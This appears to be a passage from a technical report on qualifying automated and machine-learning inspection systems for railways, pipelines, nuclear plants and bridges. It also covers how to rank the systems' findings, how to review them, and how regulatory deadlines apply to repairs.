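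A rule that a machine must be "as good as an inspector" is too vague to test because inspectors vary so much. A machine that found half the cracks would do better than the worst inspector at Purdue and far worse than the best. The regulator needs to specify a detection rate for each type and size of defect, then test the machine and a group of inspectors on the same course. Campbell and colleagues suggested a similar approach for people, a practical exam that might require them to find 50 per cent of cracks under an inch, 65 per cent of those between 1 and 3 inches, and 80 per cent of longer ones. They offered these numbers for discussion and thought they had too little data to set firm requirements.

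### What counts as the truth in a field trial

Trials on working infrastructure are more realistic than test courses, but often nobody knows where all the defects are. These trials usually compare the machine's findings with inspectors' reports instead.

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) tested TrackInspect, a system that Google developed for it, on the subway. Google Pixel phones fixed to subway cars recorded vibration and sound, software picked out unusual places, and inspectors walked the track to check them. *The New York City Subway Is Using Google Pixels*, a WIRED story, describes a small first stage, with six phones on four cars between September 2024 and January 2025. The phones produced 335 million sensor readings and 1,200 hours of audio. In the agency's announcement (MTA, 2025), a Google vice president said the system "identified 92% of the defect locations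 found by track inspectors".

This figure measures agreement with inspectors, which can differ widely from sensitivity. Suppose a line has 100 defects and inspectors find 65 of them, the average rate at Purdue. A machine that finds 92 per cent of those has found 60. It may also have found anywhere from none to all of the 35 that the inspectors missed, so its sensitivity could be anything from 60 to 95 per cent, and comparing it with inspectors cannot narrow that range.

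The announcement does not give a false-alarm rate, although the inspectors who followed up the machine's alerts could have supplied one. This makes the 92 per cent hard to interpret, because a system that reported every rough stretch of track might score just as well. The agency also fed its database of known track faults into the model. If those faults included the ones behind the 92 per cent, the score partly reflects information the model already had, so the agency should publish how it separated the faults it gave the model from those it used for testing. The pilot shows that cheap phones can pick up many of the places inspectors care about. It offers no basis for inspecting less, and the MTA presented the system as an addition to its inspectors and geometry cars.

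Models that learn from photographs have a different weakness, which is that a photograph may not show the finest cracks. The Swiss university EPFL trained software on images of concrete walls with and without cracks and planned to test it on a mountain railway between Zermatt and Brig. EPFL (2024) presented such systems as more objective than grades given by different inspectors. They should at least be more consistent. But if a person decides from the photograph whether the wall is cracked, a crack too fine for the camera is recorded as sound concrete, and the software is marked correct when it misses the crack.

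The labels can also be wrong. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 anomaly detectors on photographs of small metal parts. When scores stayed lower than expected, the researchers suspected that some of the training photographs labeled "good" were mislabeled. They ran every detector on those photographs and asked an expert to recheck any that six or more had flagged. Infrastructure owners could use the same method, as long as the expert decides the final label and agreement among the detectors is used only to choose which photographs to recheck.

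### Qualification in nuclear plants

The nuclear industry has made detection trials a formal process, called qualification, and has the longest experience with automated analysis. In a pressurised water reactor, steam generators contain thousands of thin tubes that separate radioactive water from the clean water that becomes steam. Technicians pass a probe through the tubes to create small electric currents in the metal, which cracks disturb. In the usual American practice, two parties analyse the data independently and senior analysts settle any differences. Software can act as one of the two parties without becoming the only check. Analysts and software must first pass a test on data like the plant's own. Elen and colleagues say automated analysis already supports human inspectors in this work.

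European practice follows ENIQ's methodology, which combines practical trials with a "technical justification", a document that gathers all the other evidence that an inspection will work, such as physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory results and experience at other plants. The justification is needed because realistic test pieces are expensive and can contain only a few of the flaws that might occur. Physical reasoning can sometimes show, for example, that cracks left out of the trials would be no harder to find than those included. An independent body reviews the evidence and issues a certificate, which must state any limits, such as that the method can detect cracks but not measure them. The regulator decides separately whether the method may be used.

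Physical reasoning is less help with machine learning, because nobody can fully explain which features of a signal a trained model relies on. Recommended Practice 13 therefore expects more experimental evidence. It also links what must be proved to the model's role:

| Role of the model | What the analyst examines | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Second check on the analyst's work | All the data | The model, because its results may influence the analyst |
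| Alerts during the analyst's work | All the data | The model, for the same reason |
| Filter | Only the areas the model reports | Above all, the model's ability to detect and locate flaws |
| Sole analyst | Nothing | Detection, location, type and size |

ENIQ does not exempt models that only check a person's finished work, although in principle they need no qualification. Its reason is that analysts who know a second check is coming, or who see its results, may not remain independent. The third row matters most for railways and roads. An automated survey is a filter if it sends staff only the places it flags, because nobody looks at the others.

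Conventional qualification first tests the procedure in an open trial, where the inspection team knows about the flaws and explains its results, and then tests the people in a blind trial. For machine learning, ENIQ recommends combining the two into a single blind trial, because the result depends less on the operator. The blind trial is also a final check for overfitting, in which a model does well on its development data but poorly on new data. The trial should include flaws that are physically hard to detect, and may also need to include flaw types that were scarce in the training data, even if a person would find them easily. Some flaws can be smaller than the size the system is required to detect, to show how much margin it has.

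The supplier must also freeze the software before the trial so that it stops learning. A model that keeps learning from each inspection soon differs from the one that passed. ENIQ mentions a possible compromise, in which the frozen version does the inspections while a copy learns from the new data and undergoes its own qualification later, but its guidance does not cover such schemes.

Ringhals, a Swedish nuclear plant, was the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The Finnish company Trueflaw and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, developed the system, which examined the openings in the reactor vessel's lid. The Swedish Qualification Centre had approved it for that task.

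Elen and colleagues tested other Trueflaw software for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. They scanned laboratory copies of welds between different metals, using the procedure that had produced the software's training data, and had a senior ultrasonic inspector compare each of the software's reports with the known flaws. The software found 92.5 per cent of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 out of 40. Only 44 per cent of its reports were correct, so it must have raised about 47 false alarms.

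Those are good results for an assistant, but they do not show that the software finds 90 per cent of such flaws. A system with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would find at least 37 out of 40 about 42 per cent of the time, and the researchers' 95 per cent bounds on the detection rate run from 81 to 99 per cent. Trueflaw supplied a new version a few months later. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that this version found every flaw but raised more false alarms. If the test used the same 40 flaws, finding all of them would be enough to show a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, the usual standard. But part of the improvement may come from a more sensitive setting, which leaves the analysts more reports to check.

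### Testing a grade

Many road surveys grade the condition of each length of road rather than look for individual defects, so a trial has to measure how far the grades are from the road's actual condition. The British Standards Institution published a specification for such data, PAS 2161, in 2024 with the Department for Transport's support. It sorts roads into five condition categories and does not require any particular technology. English local authorities must use accredited suppliers from the 2026–27 financial year.

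This differs from nuclear qualification in purpose as well as method. The government wants comparable statistics for the whole country, where some errors cancel out. If a system grades ten roads one category too high and ten others one category too low, the national totals may still be right. But a council using those grades to choose roads for repair would have the wrong grade for all 20. Before using survey grades as priorities, a council should therefore ask for a table that compares the system's category with the true one, road by road. One-category errors will be common near the boundaries between categories. Placing a road from the worst category in the best would be much more serious, and an average score can hide such errors.

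The true category is also hard to establish. The spread of ratings in the Federal Highway Administration's study suggests that a trial using one inspector's opinion as the standard will count some of that inspector's errors as the machine's. Independent grades from several inspectors, or a slow and careful reference survey, would be a better standard.

### When a qualification lapses

A trial result describes one system under certain conditions. Under ENIQ's methodology, certificates for equipment and procedures remain valid until something changes, while those for people normally expire after an agreed time. Correcting the wording of a manual needs no new review, but the qualification body must assess every technical change.

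The two versions of Trueflaw's software show that an update can change both detections and false alarms. The easiest check is to run the new version on stored data from the original trial and compare the results flaw by flaw, since an update that finds three more flaws may miss two that the old version found. This works only if the test data stay secret. ENIQ lets the qualification body tell a supplier its overall score, but not where the flaws were if the test pieces will be reused.

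An owner cannot test a new sensor, such as a camera, on stored data, because the old sensor recorded that data. The owner has to run the new sensor past real defects again. Changes in signal processing can also matter. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Assessment of Machine Learning for Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation of Alkali–Silica Reaction*, a 2024 study of damaged concrete, recommends processing a model's training and test data consistently.

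*New types of asset.* In another experiment that Elen and colleagues presented, researchers trained a model on a steel plate with four saw cuts, all about four inches long and equally deep, then tested it on a section of pipe with fatigue cracks. It missed all 128 scan images that contained a flaw and correctly passed all 352 that did not. Its accuracy was still 73 per cent, because most of the images showed no flaw. The same kind of model, trained on the same plate, found 97 per cent of the flawed images from a different pipe, with no false alarms. A test on that pipe alone would not have revealed the failure on the first.

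Retraining a detector for the new asset can also fail. Szklarzewski and colleagues trained and tested their detectors separately on groups of parts that differed in colour. One method scored 0.86 out of 1 on the first group and 0.17 on the second.

An asset can also develop a kind of damage that the original trial did not include. In the early 2000s, inspections at American reactors revealed failures in parts made with a nickel alloy, and the existing inspection methods had serious limitations. EPRI had to build new test pieces before it could qualify methods for those parts (EPRI Journal, 2026).

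There is less evidence on the effects of weather. At Purdue, inspectors found slightly more cracks on warmer days and tended to raise more false alarms on windy ones. Snow, standing water and low sun cause problems for cameras. An owner can either include these conditions in the trial or exclude them from the qualification. If the owner excludes snow, a camera survey done in snow should not count as an inspection, and someone has to schedule another.

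Sometimes the conditions change without anyone noticing. To catch this, ENIQ suggests watching the false-alarm rate. Sound material is far more common than defects, so a model given unfamiliar data will probably raise extra false alarms before anyone discovers a missed defect. This warning is useful but not reliable, since the model that missed every crack in the pipe raised no false alarms.

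## Turning survey findings into a ranked list with deadlines

Even a machine that has passed its trial usually reports more places than crews can visit at once, so the owner has to decide which to visit first. Some are false alarms, and the others differ in how soon they could fail and how much harm a failure would do.

### 244 findings and 100 visits

Suppose an owner surveys 10,000 segments of track, 50 of which need urgent repair. The machine has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it reports 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the other 9,950 segments, which adds 199 reports. The list therefore has 244 segments, of which 45 need urgent repair.

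Crews can visit 100 segments this month. If the list is in random order, they can expect to reach about 18 of the 45 urgent segments on it (100 × 45/244). The other 27 stay on the list, and the 5 missed segments were never on it. The table shows what would happen if the owner improved one thing at a time.

| Change | Entries on the list | Urgent segments reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 244 | 18 |
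| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 249 | 20 |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 145 | 31 |
| Crews make 200 visits | 244 | 37 |
| Ranking puts every real finding in the top 100 | 244 | 45 |

Perfect detection gains only two segments, because the extra findings go into the same disordered queue. Even a mediocre ranking could help more than a better sensor. Desk review can also shorten the list before anyone travels.

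At 100 visits a month, crews working in random order would reach the last urgent segments in the third month. A 30-day deadline alone would not speed them up, and the owner would miss it at about 27 urgent segments unless it found more crews, ordered the list better or restricted traffic in the meantime.

### Severity bands on American pipelines

The simplest way to order a list is to sort findings into bands and give each band a deadline:

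deadline = date of discovery + time allowed for the most urgent band whose limits the flaw meets

American pipeline operators have worked this way since the early 2000s. An in-line inspection tool, or pig, estimates the size of each flaw, and the estimate determines the band. The table gives the main bands for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids near towns, water intakes and other sensitive places. The bands come from *Pipeline integrity management in high consequence areas*, as it stood in July 2026 in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules.

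| Category | What the operator must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Cut the pressure or shut the line until the repair is complete | Metal loss through more than 80% of the wall; predicted burst pressure below the maximum operating pressure; dent on the top of the pipe deeper than 6% of its diameter |
| 60-day | Schedule evaluation and repair within 60 days | Top dent deeper than 3%; bottom dent with cracking or metal loss |
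| 180-day | Schedule evaluation and repair within 180 days | General corrosion through more than 50% of the wall; a crack confirmed by digging; top dent deeper than 2% |
| Other | Evaluate, and schedule a repair if appropriate | Anything else that could weaken the pipe |

Bands are easy to audit, but they don't rank the flaws within each band. A 3.1 per cent dent and a 5.9 per cent dent can both wait 60 days. The limits also don't reflect how fast a flaw is growing, how many people live near it, or whether the operator has enough crews.

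The deadline also depends on the date of "discovery", when the operator has enough information to recognise a threat. The operator normally has up to 180 days after the survey to get that information, so a flaw with a 180-day repair deadline can go unrepaired for almost a year after the tool passed it.

The American pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), wants to change the bands. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), a proposal on which it took comments until 8 September, would merge the 60-day and 180-day categories into one "near-term" category with a one-year deadline for these liquid pipelines. It would also rely more on the failure pressure ratio:

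failure pressure ratio = predicted failure pressure ÷ maximum operating pressure

Engineers calculate the predicted failure pressure from the size of the flaw and the strength and thickness of the pipe, then divide it by the pipe's normal maximum pressure. At a ratio of 1.0, the pipe could fail at that maximum. Metal loss or a crack with a ratio of 1.1 or less would need an immediate response, and one with a ratio above 1.1 and up to 1.39 would need a near-term response.

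For corroded pipe, this would tighten the top band, which now starts below 1.0, and give operators more time to deal with less severe flaws. The argument for the ratio is that a short, deep pit may be less dangerous than a long, shallow groove, so depth alone is a poor guide. Because the engineering analysis is expensive, smaller operators asked to keep the depth limits as well, and PHMSA agreed.

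### How measurement error changes the deadline

PHMSA illustrates the effect of error with a pipeline that has a maximum pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and a flaw predicted to fail at 1,390 psi. If the tool's inaccuracy makes that prediction uncertain by 10 per cent, the pipe might burst anywhere between 1,251 and 1,529 psi.

The same error matters more near the immediate limit. A predicted failure pressure of 1,110 psi gives a ratio of 1.11, which would put the flaw in the one-year category. But the true failure pressure could be as low as 999 psi, slightly below the line's maximum allowed pressure.

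Depth limits have the same weakness. According to PHMSA, a common type of magnetic tool measures the depth of corrosion to within 10 per cent of the wall thickness 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, one reading in ten is too shallow by more than 10 per cent of the wall thickness. One in ten pits that go 90 per cent of the way through the wall would then read as less than 80 per cent and fall below the depth limit for immediate repair, though the burst-pressure calculation might still show that they need it.

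The remedy is to add the likely error to the measured size before choosing a band. The rules already require operators to consider tool tolerance when they identify flaws. Adding the error moves more flaws into the urgent bands, so crews will dig up some pipe that turns out to be sound enough.

Regulators and industry have argued over where to put this allowance. In 2022 PHMSA required an immediate response to cracks in gas pipelines at a ratio of 1.25 or less, a threshold that included room for tool error. The gas pipeline industry argued that 1.1 was enough. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2024 because PHMSA had not properly weighed its costs and benefits. The 2026 proposal adopts 1.1 but would require operators to add the allowance for error themselves and have a qualified expert do the analysis. This rewards operators for buying more accurate tools, but it leaves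 much less margin if an operator forgets the allowance.

### Why nobody dug at Marshall

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, left out the allowance. On 25 July 2010, its Line 6B ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, and released about 843,000 gallons of crude oil. Control-room staff did not recognise the rupture for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice, and those restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the spill, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary *Marshall, Michigan* (2012).

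An inspection tool had recorded the flaw in 2005, five years before the rupture. According to the NTSB accident report, Enbridge's contractor, PII, sent an ultrasonic crack detector through the line and reported more than 7,000 features. Six were on the length of pipe that later broke, and one of those, 51.6 inches long, lay directly over the rupture site.

A junior analyst at PII labelled all six features "crack-field", meaning a cluster of small cracks. During the final quality check, a supervisor changed the label to "crack-like", meaning a single crack. Enbridge's rule was to dig up a cluster if its longest crack exceeded 2.5 inches. It dug up a single crack if the reported depth exceeded 40 per cent of the wall thickness, or if the calculated failure pressure was below 796 psi, the pressure the pipe had withstood in a test when new. None of the six met the rule for single cracks, so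 Enbridge did not dig.

After the accident, PII re-examined the data and concluded that all six were clusters. The longest crack in the 51.6-inch feature measured 3.5 inches, so the junior analyst's label would probably have led to a dig. Even with the wrong label, the calculation should have flagged the feature. The table compares what Enbridge used with what the NTSB thought it should have used.

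| Input | Enbridge's assessment | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wall thickness | 0.285 inch, a figure the crack tool recorded for its own use | 0.25 inch, the nominal thickness |
| Error in crack depth | None | 0.02 inch, the tool's stated tolerance |
| Corrosion around the crack | None | Wall loss that a 2004 survey had already found there |
| Pressure below which to dig | 796 psi | 867 psi, Enbridge's own standard for corrosion |

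The NTSB reran the assessment with Enbridge's software and found that any one of these corrections would have put the feature on the list for excavation. The corrosion mattered because the tool measured a crack's depth from the surface beside it. Where corrosion had already thinned the wall, the crack reached deeper into the pipe than the tool measured.

The pressure standard is the hardest to defend. Enbridge accepted that its crack tools were less accurate than its corrosion tools, and it assumed that cracks grew faster, yet it gave cracks the smaller safety margin. Of the 929 features labelled as single cracks, 29 met its crack standard for digging, while 61 would have met the corrosion standard.

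After another of its pipelines ruptured at Glenavon, Saskatchewan, in 2007, Enbridge began adding tool tolerance to its crack calculations for that line, but it never reran the 2005 data for Line 6B. An owner that corrects its ranking method should also apply the correction to old findings, since crews may still be relying on the old ranking.

Misclassification can also keep a flaw off the list. An Enbridge line at Neche, North Dakota, ruptured in January 2010, five months after a crack survey. According to PHMSA, the tool had recorded the crack, but the contractor misclassified it during analysis and did not report it to Enbridge.

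### Probability times consequence

TWI's *Risk Assessment Model for Rail Track Inspection*, from a British engineering research organisation, uses the standard formula for a risk score:

*R* = *P* × *C*

Here *P* is the expected number of defects per mile and *C* is the cost in pounds per defect, so *R* is in pounds per mile. TWI estimated *P* for British railway lines from traffic, local population, maximum speed and season. For *C*, it considered the costs of a broken rail that derails a train, a broken rail that does not, and a small defect that never becomes a break.

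A score like this helps an owner choose which line to survey more often. It is less useful for ranking the findings from a survey, because two segments with the same traffic and speed get similar scores even if one has a visible crack. An owner could replace *P* with the chance that a measured flaw will fail before the next visit, but that is much harder to estimate.

Multiplication also treats very different risks as equal. A line with 0.2 defects per mile at £50,000 each scores £10,000 per mile, and so does a line with 0.01 defects per mile at £1 million each. The owner may reasonably want to inspect the second line first, because its failures are disasters. The formula also doesn't set a deadline. TWI relies on experts to turn risk levels into inspection intervals.

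### Forecasts of deterioration

A forecast ranks flaws by how long they have left. In its simplest form,

time left = (critical size − present size) ÷ growth rate

and the owner divides the result by a safety factor to decide when to look again. Suppose a crack is 0.08 inch deep, would fail at 0.20 inch and grows by 0.01 inch a year. It has 12 years left, and a safety factor of two gives an inspection in six.

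This leaves out the consequences of failure and depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the crack grows ten times faster than assumed, failure will come in a little over a year. Cracks also tend to grow faster as they deepen, which a constant rate doesn't account for.

Enbridge used a more detailed version of this method for Line 6B. It calculated how repeated changes in pressure would enlarge each remaining crack, then scheduled the next crack survey within half the shortest predicted time to failure. That interval was longer than the five years allowed by federal rules, so the five-year limit applied, and the next survey was under way in 2010 when the pipe broke. The NTSB found that the model covered ordinary metal fatigue but not fatigue in a corrosive environment, which can make cracks grow at least ten times as fast, so halving the forecast could not make up for the omission.

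PHMSA now proposes a safety factor of two for forecasts of dents in gas pipelines and five for dents in hazardous liquid pipelines. It also argues for raising the crack depth that requires immediate repair in gas pipelines from 50 to 70 per cent of the wall thickness, partly by citing a study in which some cracks in that range could survive for at least a century in a typical gas pipeline. Marshall is a reason to ask how typical a particular pipeline is before relying on such a result.

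### Scheduling a limited number of crews

Bands, risk scores and forecasts all rate one place at a time. A crew that drives to the top ten places in order may spend most of its shift on the road. Optimisation instead chooses a whole plan, usually by minimising expected cost:

minimise the expected value of (travel cost + Σ αᵢ *f*ᵢ)

In this formula, *f*ᵢ is 1 if site *i* fails before a crew reaches it and 0 otherwise, and αᵢ is the penalty for that failure. The plan also has limits. For example, each crew can visit at most three sites per shift and must return to the depot before the shift ends.

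*Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection* (Estrada-Garcia and Shen, 2026) compares two ways of finding such plans on simulated problems based on the roads and storm drains of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. One is an exact optimisation method that calculates how far its plan could be from the best possible one. The other is reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and error in a simulator.

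On road networks with 21 and 42 sites, the learned plans cost on average 17.6 to 25.5 per cent more than the optimum after 15 minutes of training. The exact method found the optimum and proved it was optimal in 30 seconds to 14 minutes. With ten minutes of computing, learning found cheaper plans than the exact method on two of three larger drainage problems, but with two hours the exact method found cheaper plans on all three. Most inspection plans are made days ahead, so two hours of computing is rarely a problem. The case for learning is stronger during a storm, when plans may have to change within minutes.

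The study also shows that rating sites separately can mislead. In some simulations, a blocked drain hastened failures at sites downhill, and planning for this cut costs by 16.5 to 27.9 per cent. In one sample, four vulnerable drains had failed in between 21 and 32 per cent of runs. Under the new plan they failed in at most 2 per cent, though two drains that put few others at risk failed more often. But when planners assumed that failures spread strongly and they did not spread at all, costs rose by 16.8 per cent. An owner therefore needs evidence that failures spread before planning for it.

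The model's most serious limitation for inspection is that it assumes the operator knows at the start of each shift which sites have failed. That is plausible for a flooded street, but not for a crack that only a visit would reveal. Estrada-Garcia and Shen say that hidden failures would need a different kind of model.

### A bridge model that gave every photograph the same score

Optimisation needs a sensible estimate of each site's condition, and several groups hope to get one from photographs. Yasuno (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, trained a model that writes a description of the damage in a picture, using photographs and inspectors' notes from Japanese bridges. Fixed rules then pick out key facts from the description and calculate a score between 0 and 1:

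score = 0.35 × damage type + 0.40 × severity + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × extent

Some dangerous combinations, such as severe exposure of the steel reinforcement, add a bonus to the score. A score of 0.85 or more means "immediate", and lower scores fall into four other bands.

Yasuno tested the system on 800 images. A quality filter rejected 73 of them, and the other 727 all got the same score, 0.54, which put them in the middle band. The model had learned to write nearly the same thing about every image, whatever it showed. It mentioned the main girder every time and exposed reinforcement 99.6 per cent of the time. When every entry on a list ties, the order is random, and in the 10,000-segment example inspectors would reach 18 urgent segments instead of 45.

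The usual checks did not reveal the problem. A second language model rated all 727 descriptions as high quality because it assessed them one at a time, and each was a plausible account of a damaged bridge. The descriptions were also similar enough to the inspectors' notes to meet Yasuno's threshold for use in sorting repairs. A better test would have been whether the bridges that inspectors considered urgent ranked near the top.

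Yasuno reports the failure and suggests training the model on a more balanced set of bridge parts and telling it to describe only what is visible. Even if these changes work, a score from one photograph won't account for how fast the damage is growing or how much traffic the bridge carries.

### Who sets the weights

Somebody has to choose the weights, which in Yasuno's scheme are 0.40 for severity and 0.35 for damage type. Suppose two findings have the same location and extent, but one scores 1.0 for severity and 0.6 for damage type, and the other scores the reverse. The first ranks higher under Yasuno's weights. If the two weights were swapped, the second would rank higher, with no change in either bridge.

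Yasuno put the weights in a file that engineers can read and edit. In TWI's formula, the equivalent choice is the cost of a derailment, including the value the owner puts on a life. For Estrada-Garcia and Shen, it is the penalty for each failure. These are judgements about safety and money, so the duty holder should make them and take responsibility for them rather than accept a supplier's default settings.

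Pipeline limits get more public scrutiny than most. PHMSA must publish its reasons and take comments, and anyone with standing can challenge the result in court, as the gas industry did. The Pipeline Safety Trust warned against weakening the current rules. By contrast, Enbridge chose its own margin for cracks. It told PHMSA it was changing how it assessed them, but the NTSB found no evidence that PHMSA had asked why the margin was lower than the one for corrosion.

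Whether an engineer can trace a rank to its causes depends on the method. With bands, the engineer needs a measurement and a table. With Yasuno's score, an engineer can work back from 0.54 to the words "main girder" and "exposed reinforcement", but would have to open the photograph to discover the error. EPFL's crack-detection software helps with that step by highlighting the pixels behind its result, so an engineer can see whether they show a crack or a shadow.

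Plans from an optimiser are harder to explain, since a site may come first only because it is on the way to another. The engineer can make the optimiser put a different site first and see how much the expected cost rises. With a plan from reinforcement learning, the engineer can't make this comparison unless someone builds a separate tool for it.

To make each rank traceable, the owner should also keep the finding's original reading, its likely error, its label, the name of anyone who changed the label, and the version of the calculation. It would help if the software showed the smallest change that would move the finding into a more urgent band. For the 51.6-inch crack at Marshall, an extra 0.02 inch of depth was enough to do this.

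## Checking the machine's findings and carrying out the repair

The Marshall rupture followed a mistake in *desk review*, in which a qualified person checks a finding against the recorded data. This check determines whether anyone slows the trains or sends a crew.

### From alert to repair

The reviewer checks a geometry finding against the strip chart, a plot of the measurements along the track, and a camera finding against the picture. A sudden spike in gauge at a frog is probably an error, while a gradual widening that also appears in last month's survey is probably real.

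The reviewer then accepts or rejects the finding. As with the machine's own errors, a wrong acceptance will probably be noticed at the site, while a wrong rejection stays hidden until at least the next survey. Rejections therefore need a written reason, and a second person should recheck some of them.

After a finding is accepted, an inspector checks it at the asset, a step called *field verification*. The inspector needs the location, the type of defect and the reported size, and should record whether the defect was confirmed, differed from the report or could not be found. "Not found" is different from "false alarm", because a real defect can be hard to find on foot.

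Someone must also slow or stop traffic to protect it. If the defect could derail the next train, this has to happen before anyone visits the site. If the track turns out to be sound, the railroad has lost only some time. When a measurement is only slightly over the limit, the visit can reasonably come first.

After the repair, somebody measures again and lifts the restriction. The record should show who made each decision and why, as well as when the survey took place, when the review ended and when the trains slowed. Szklarzewski and colleagues describe how inspectors of metal parts at Los Alamos National Laboratory used to look at pictures in one program and type their decisions into a spreadsheet. This did not preserve the defect's location on the part or the reason for a rejection. In the new tool, an inspector accepts, rejects or redraws the area the software marked, and the review history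 is saved.

### Network Rail's image review

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has checked camera findings this way for years. Its system, plain line pattern recognition (PLPR), covers track without switches or crossings. Cameras under five monitoring trains take a picture every 0.8 millimetres, and Network Rail says the system can find missing fasteners, excess ballast and ineffective rail clamps. The pictures of possible defects go to inspectors in Derby. Modern Railways' *Second PLPR Facility Opened in Derby* reported that the trains had replaced manual inspections on 8,500 miles of track.

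Under a Network Rail standard, the system does not cover switches and crossings, jointed track, some types of fastening, or track painted white to keep it cool. Staff inspect all of these in the usual way.

The most useful public figures on alerts cover only rail clamps. *Technology Adoption in Network Rail* (2023), a review by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reported over 130,000 suspected damaged clamps a year. Nearly half were false alarms caused by debris, which sent people onto the track unnecessarily. Network Rail then added a deep-learning model, hoping to screen out 85 per cent of the false alarms. The model screened out 95 to 98 per cent.

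| Clamp alerts per year (approximate) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 65,000 | 65,000, if the model loses none |
| False alarms | 65,000 | 1,300 to 3,250 |
| False alarms as a share of alerts | 50% | 2% to 5% |

Network Rail was able to cut its team of examiners by six. The first row is the weak point, because ORR reported that detection remained accurate in the trial but gave no figure for real faults that the new model discarded. If the model discarded 1 per cent of real faults, about 650 damaged clamps a year would never reach an examiner. ORR wanted to find out whether research spending had produced technology that people used, and for this project it interviewed the manager responsible for data collection. Its review is good evidence that the model saves work, but much weaker evidence that it catches every fault.

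The figures may also go out of date quickly, because error rates will have to be measured again for new cameras. Network Rail's *Technical Authority CP7 Delivery Plan Year 3 update* (2026) includes plans to expand automated inspection and the automatic identification of defects. In a 2025 tender notice, Network Rail sought a new monitoring service and said that the present fleet would be retired as the new service came into use.

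### Condition 8 of the track waiver

The American waiver makes these steps legal duties. Under Condition 8, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) treats every exception from a geometry survey as a defect unless a qualified person reviews the data and finds it erroneous. A reviewer who is unsure must therefore accept the finding. The railroad must verify every defect in the field. It must protect multiclass drop defects "upon notification" and all others within 24 hours of notification.

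The reviewer has some reason to reject findings, though. The railroad trains and qualifies its own reviewers, and each rejection spares it a slow order (a temporary speed limit). Each rejection also lowers the defect rate, which the railroad must keep under a ceiling to keep using the waiver.

The bigger weakness is that both deadlines run from notification, which happens once the reviewer has finished reviewing and validating the data. The time before that does not count towards either deadline. The table shows the longest time that trains could run over an unprotected defect.

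| Time from survey to end of review | Multiclass drop defect | Other defect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 26 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |

For the most dangerous defects, the only delay is the time the review takes. Condition 8 limits that time only by requiring review "promptly and without unreasonable delay that might pose a heightened safety risk". The railroads had asked for 48 hours to deal with multiclass drops and 72 hours for other defects. The regulator refused, noting that BNSF had met the shorter deadlines under its earlier waiver without problems. But a railroad that took two days to review a multiclass drop could still leave it unprotected for the 48 hours the regulator had refused to allow.

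AAR, the railroads' trade association, points out that the rules for faster passenger track give a railroad two days to analyse the data, verify defects in the field and take remedial action such as a slow order. If the same two days applied here and included the waiver's 24 hours for protection, 24 hours would remain for the review. Twenty-four hours seems a reasonable maximum for a one-class drop. It is too long for a multiclass drop, because in that time a line with 30 trains a day might carry 30 trains at 60 miles an hour over track fit for only 10 miles an hour.

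The software can label the exception a multiclass drop before anyone reviews it, so a railroad could slow trains based on the label alone and lift the restriction if the reviewer finds an error. Such restrictions should be rare. BMWED counts one multiclass drop in CSX's 26,730 miles of automated surveys in April 2026, although the software may have applied the label more often before review.

It will be hard for outsiders to tell whether railroads review findings promptly. The Federal Railroad Administration's list of items for the monthly defect report includes the field measurement and the remedy, but not the time of the review. However, the reports must contain whatever is needed to show compliance, and the agency can request further records, so it could ask for the times of survey, review and protection for each defect.

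Condition 8 also sets no deadline for the field visit and no procedure for when the inspector finds nothing. Under its literal wording, only a review of the data can cancel a defect, so a defect that an inspector cannot find still counts.

### The CSX findings that inspectors could not locate

Inspectors reportedly could not locate a third of CSX's automated findings in April, about 20 out of 60. BMWED does not say why.

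A defect that a geometry car reports and an inspector cannot confirm may be a false alarm, but it may also be real, because the car measures track under load, as the Volpe Center notes, and an inspector with a hand gauge usually does not. Suppose an inspector measures 4 feet 9⅜ inches on Class 4 track, where the limit is 4 feet 9½ inches. If the rails spread another quarter of an inch under a train, the gauge becomes 4 feet 9⅝ inches, which exceeds the limit, as the car reported. The inspector can allow for that movement only after noticing or measuring it.

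The table lists the likely causes and the evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Sensor error | The chart shows an isolated spike, and other runs over the same spot show sound track |
| Movement under load | Several runs repeat the reading, and a hand measurement matches it only with a heavy vehicle on the track |
| Wrong location | The inspector finds the same defect a short distance away |
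| Reading close to the limit | The excess is no larger than the normal difference between runs |
| Repair before the visit | Maintenance records show work there after the survey |

CSX may already have much of this evidence. Its April surveys covered enough miles for about six passes, so many of the disputed places should have several readings. It also plans to use three kinds of equipment under the waiver: nine unstaffed boxcars, two geometry cars and a system mounted on a locomotive. If most of the unconfirmed findings came from one kind, a fault in that equipment would be the more likely cause.

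Repeated readings can still be wrong, because an instrument can make the same error at the same frog each time. BMWED found repeated detections of the same defects in the filings of BNSF and Union Pacific, another large freight railroad, and treats them as a sign that the surveys are not leading to timely repairs. That is possible, but a railroad may also have slowed the trains and scheduled the repair for later. The remedy recorded for each defect would show which of these happened.

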